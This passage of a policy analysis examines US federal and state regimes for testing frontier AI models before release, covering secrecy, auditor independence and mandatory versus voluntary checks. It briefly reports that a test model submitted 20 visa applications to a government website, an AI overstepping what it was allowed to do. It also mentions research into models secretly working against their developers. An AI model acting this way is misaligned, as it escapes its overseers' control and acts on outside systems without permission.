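The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at troubleshooting work with pathogens would fall below the order's threshold, even though the damage from biological misuse could be far harder to undo.

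The agencies had 60 days to turn the order into a working framework, and they finished it by early August. As of 10 September, the White House had told companies what the framework contains but had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. While the government reviewed a model, the developer would limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log who used it.

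Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their public form. This would help with the problem UK AISI had when it couldn't verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards, but testing so late leaves little time for repairs. The framework excludes open models, the only kind that a developer can't withdraw after release.

Even the companies in the scheme may not know exactly what they have been offered. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that those who saw the final text in August weren't allowed to scan or photograph it and were essentially relying on memory. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objects to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

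Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Developers might train on a published benchmark, as OpenAI feared had happened with ExploitBench, and publishing detailed hacking tests could help attackers. Neither reason applies to the definition of a covered model or to how the government chooses its partners.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency has the authority to catch a mistake. It also objects that the order has no criteria for trusted partners. The group proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, and that NIST publish criteria for partners based on what they do.

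These centres can't normally take outside work, so they don't rely on AI companies for money. But they might hesitate to contradict the Defense Department, because they depend on it and it also oversees the NSA. A second opinion from them would still be better than none, and they already have the cleared staff and secure buildings that a classified benchmark requires.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model: a major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. It also warns that federal systems become a target for attackers when they hold sensitive details about many models.

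The government has stronger powers than the order suggests. Ten days after Trump signed it, officials used export controls against Claude Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to repair a filter. But no rule published beforehand specified what kind of jailbreak would lead to a ban.

### The White House accord and the order to report incidents

On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary pledge called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls on their models, teams to run those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to supervise the work. Trump called the pledge "morally binding", but in November his administration still hadn't explained how it would monitor compliance.

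The two sides agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" for the board committees to have met by then. None of these dates depends on a model's release, so a company could release a model before its auditor starts work. The controls are chiefly meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, rather than to stop customers from misusing them.

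ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November and cited the accord as one reason. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will help analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than auditing. The assessors can see source code, training data and unfinished models, which is far more access than SecureBio had for Astra. But OpenAI chose all four and decided what each would study.

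The government has used firmer language about incidents. In October, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, announced that AI companies must report security incidents and repair the damage. Anthropic had just disclosed that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that the announcement contained no penalties or means of enforcement.

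This probably does not amount to a legal duty. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting a few days later, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s AI task force starts work* (2026). On 17 October it was still considering mandatory reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Its recommendations are due in February 2027. It has commissioned a report on AI risks that covers biosecurity, which the June order's benchmark left out.

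### What the states ask for before release

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risk, chooses safeguards, reviews before release whether they are adequate, and uses outside assessors. Catastrophic risk means the possibility of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

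By the time it releases a new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessment, including how far outsiders took part. It can comply by reporting that they took no part, because SB 53 requires a developer to keep its promises but lets it decide how much to promise. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, only 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company with these duties.

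New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law. Developers will have to publish a framework and an account of their risk assessment, and report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days. Neither law requires a particular filter, an identity check or a staged release.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside assessment by requiring annual audits from 2028, but these need not come before a release. If a developer releases major models about 110 days apart, it could release three between audits.

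Two other California bills deal with the assessors. The original 2025 version of SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers gain a defence in lawsuits over injuries and damage. The 2025 version of AB 1405 proposed a state register for AI auditors and rules on their conduct. Neither version required developers to get an audit before release, but SB 813 would have rewarded those that did. This could work well if the certifiers were strict, but if they competed for customers by being lenient, developers would gain legal protection with very little testing.

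A state can also act without a special AI law. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its model tests, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. If Bonta wins, a court could impose safety checks on tests run long before public release, which is more than SB 53 does directly.

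Federal rules could still override state ones. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In February 2026 the White House called a Utah bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate. Its requirements were modest: published safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

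The original version of the FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in the House of Representatives, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the state laws. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline, but not yet the full text, of a revised version that would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, which probably improves the revised version's chances.

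### The capacity and independence of the public testers

Any duty to let the government test a model is useful only if the government has people who can test it. The US centre, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press reported in November that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre had no permanent leader, and the head of its parent institute was filling in.

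CAISI's workload has grown. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. If each of these five companies releases a major model every 110 days, there are about 17 releases a year, and the centre could spend around $600,000 on each, even if it did nothing else. Most of that would probably go to experienced staff, since UK AISI took five months to build a single test network, Zero Energy.

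The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that the White House ordered this in June, citing national security, and that testing continued, with results going to other parts of government. The public therefore can't compare a developer's claims with what federal testers found.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring more money and influence, and both could happen. Earlier in 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose",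 as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts. A developer in that position could reasonably doubt that a secret review of its next model would be only about safety.

UK AISI has more money and still publishes its results, but it has no legal right to access models and depends on agreements with companies that are mostly American. In September there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. That month UK AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

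The administration reportedly reversed its request in October. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express, he conceded that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A British law requiring access would only partly solve this problem, because it could keep an untested model off the British market but couldn't make a US company defy its own government.

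### Mandatory or voluntary checks?

The best evidence for mandatory checks is that voluntary access easily shrinks or disappears. UK AISI's access depended on a decision in Washington, SecureBio lost a day of its agreed time with Astra, and CAISSI's results disappeared from public view. None of this happened because the tests had become less useful. A law could guarantee assessors a minimum amount of time, a suitable version of the model and the right to publish. It would also cover developers that refuse to cooperate, which are probably the ones that most need checking. Competition is another reason for a law, because a company that delays a launch for testing loses customers to rivals that don't delay, unless all of them have to wait.

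Supporters of voluntary checks also have good evidence, above all the work that CAISI and UK AISI did with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. No law required the companies to give such deep access or to repair faults so quickly. If they had been dealing with a regulator that could fine them, their lawyers might have advised them to hand over only what the law demanded. But both companies were willing to cooperate, so their example is little evidence of how unwilling companies would act.

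Industry groups also warn about cost. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued at a debate that differing state rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That figure covers all AI laws and depends on the association's assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI without them. It is poor evidence against pre-release checks, particularly since SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

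A more serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to write good rules. The thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations measure the computing used in training, not what a model can do. A developer could train a smaller model on a stronger one's answers and give it dangerous abilities while staying below the thresholds. A law that prescribed a particular filter or red-teaming method might be out of date before it took effect. At the same debate, Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was arguing against a proposal to freeze state laws for that long, but the pace of change is also a reason to keep technical details out of any statute.

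The withdrawal of Fable 5 supports arguments both for and against mandatory checks. It shows the risk of letting officials stop a release without an agreed measure of danger. But the government already has this power, and keeping the other checks voluntary does not limit it. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would protect developers better than the present arrangement.

The two sides also disagree less than it seems, because supporters of compulsory checks argue mostly about access, time and disclosure, while opponents argue mostly about technical methods. A law can require an independent evaluation and let the evaluators choose the tests, which is roughly what the EU's Code does. We don't yet know whether this makes releases safer, because the Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August. Useful evidence would include how often developers rely on the Code's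 two exceptions, and whether the outside evaluations it requires lead developers to delay launches or repair safeguards.
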